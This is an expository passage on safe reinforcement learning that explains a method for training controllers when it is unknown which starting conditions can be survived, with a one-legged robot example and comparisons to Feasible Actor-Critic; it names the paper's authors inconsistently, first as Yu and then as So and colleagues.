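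Experiments are safer in a simulator, but it is still hard to tell states that no controller could survive from states that the current controller has not yet learned to handle. Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that one safe run proves a starting condition feasible if outcomes are not random. A failed run does not prove it infeasible, because a better controller might have succeeded.

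Training needs to distinguish impossible situations from hard ones that a controller could survive. For example, a car might have to learn to brake behind another in any weather. If training focuses on the worst case, it may settle on a snowstorm at a speed from which every controller would fail to stop, and the car learns nothing. If training uses average conditions instead, the car sees few of the hard cases that it could learn to survive.

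The method of So and colleagues keeps a list of every starting condition that some version of the controller has survived. A classifier learns from a mixture of this list and the current controller's runs. Suppose that, for one starting condition, 80% of the examples come from the list and 20% come from current runs, all of which fail. The classifier should then give that condition an 80% chance of being feasible, so it still rates as probably feasible even if the current controller temporarily fails there. A condition that no version has survived gets 0%, whether survival is impossible or the controller just hasn't learned how.

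Because the classifier cannot separate those two cases, training deliberately revisits conditions that the classifier labels infeasible, along with conditions that the controller once survived but now handles badly. In one test, a simulated one-legged robot had to avoid falling through a small gap between two platforms. Once it could stay safe elsewhere, about a third of its practice went to the gap, and it eventually learned to recover there. The robot did not learn to do this under a comparison method that spread practice more widely.

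Across the tests, the method covered over 50% more of the challenging starting conditions than the best existing method. The overall safety rates include only starting conditions from which at least one method stayed safe, so they leave out any feasible condition where every method failed. So and colleagues also note that randomness would undermine the approach, because a single safe run could then be luck.

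This is a firmer basis for judging feasibility than the growing multipliers in Feasible Actor-Critic, which depend on how training goes. It also avoids the composition gap, because a run that avoids every hazard proves that the hazards can be avoided together, which no set of separate scores can prove. An engineer could save each state in which a filter found no acceptable action and train a controller from those states in a simulator. If the simulator is accurate, every state from which the controller avoids every hazard was feasible, and the successful run provides new data for the critics that rejected its first action. If the controller fails from a state, that state's feasibility remains undecided unless the best learned score is further below zero than the critics' errors could explain.
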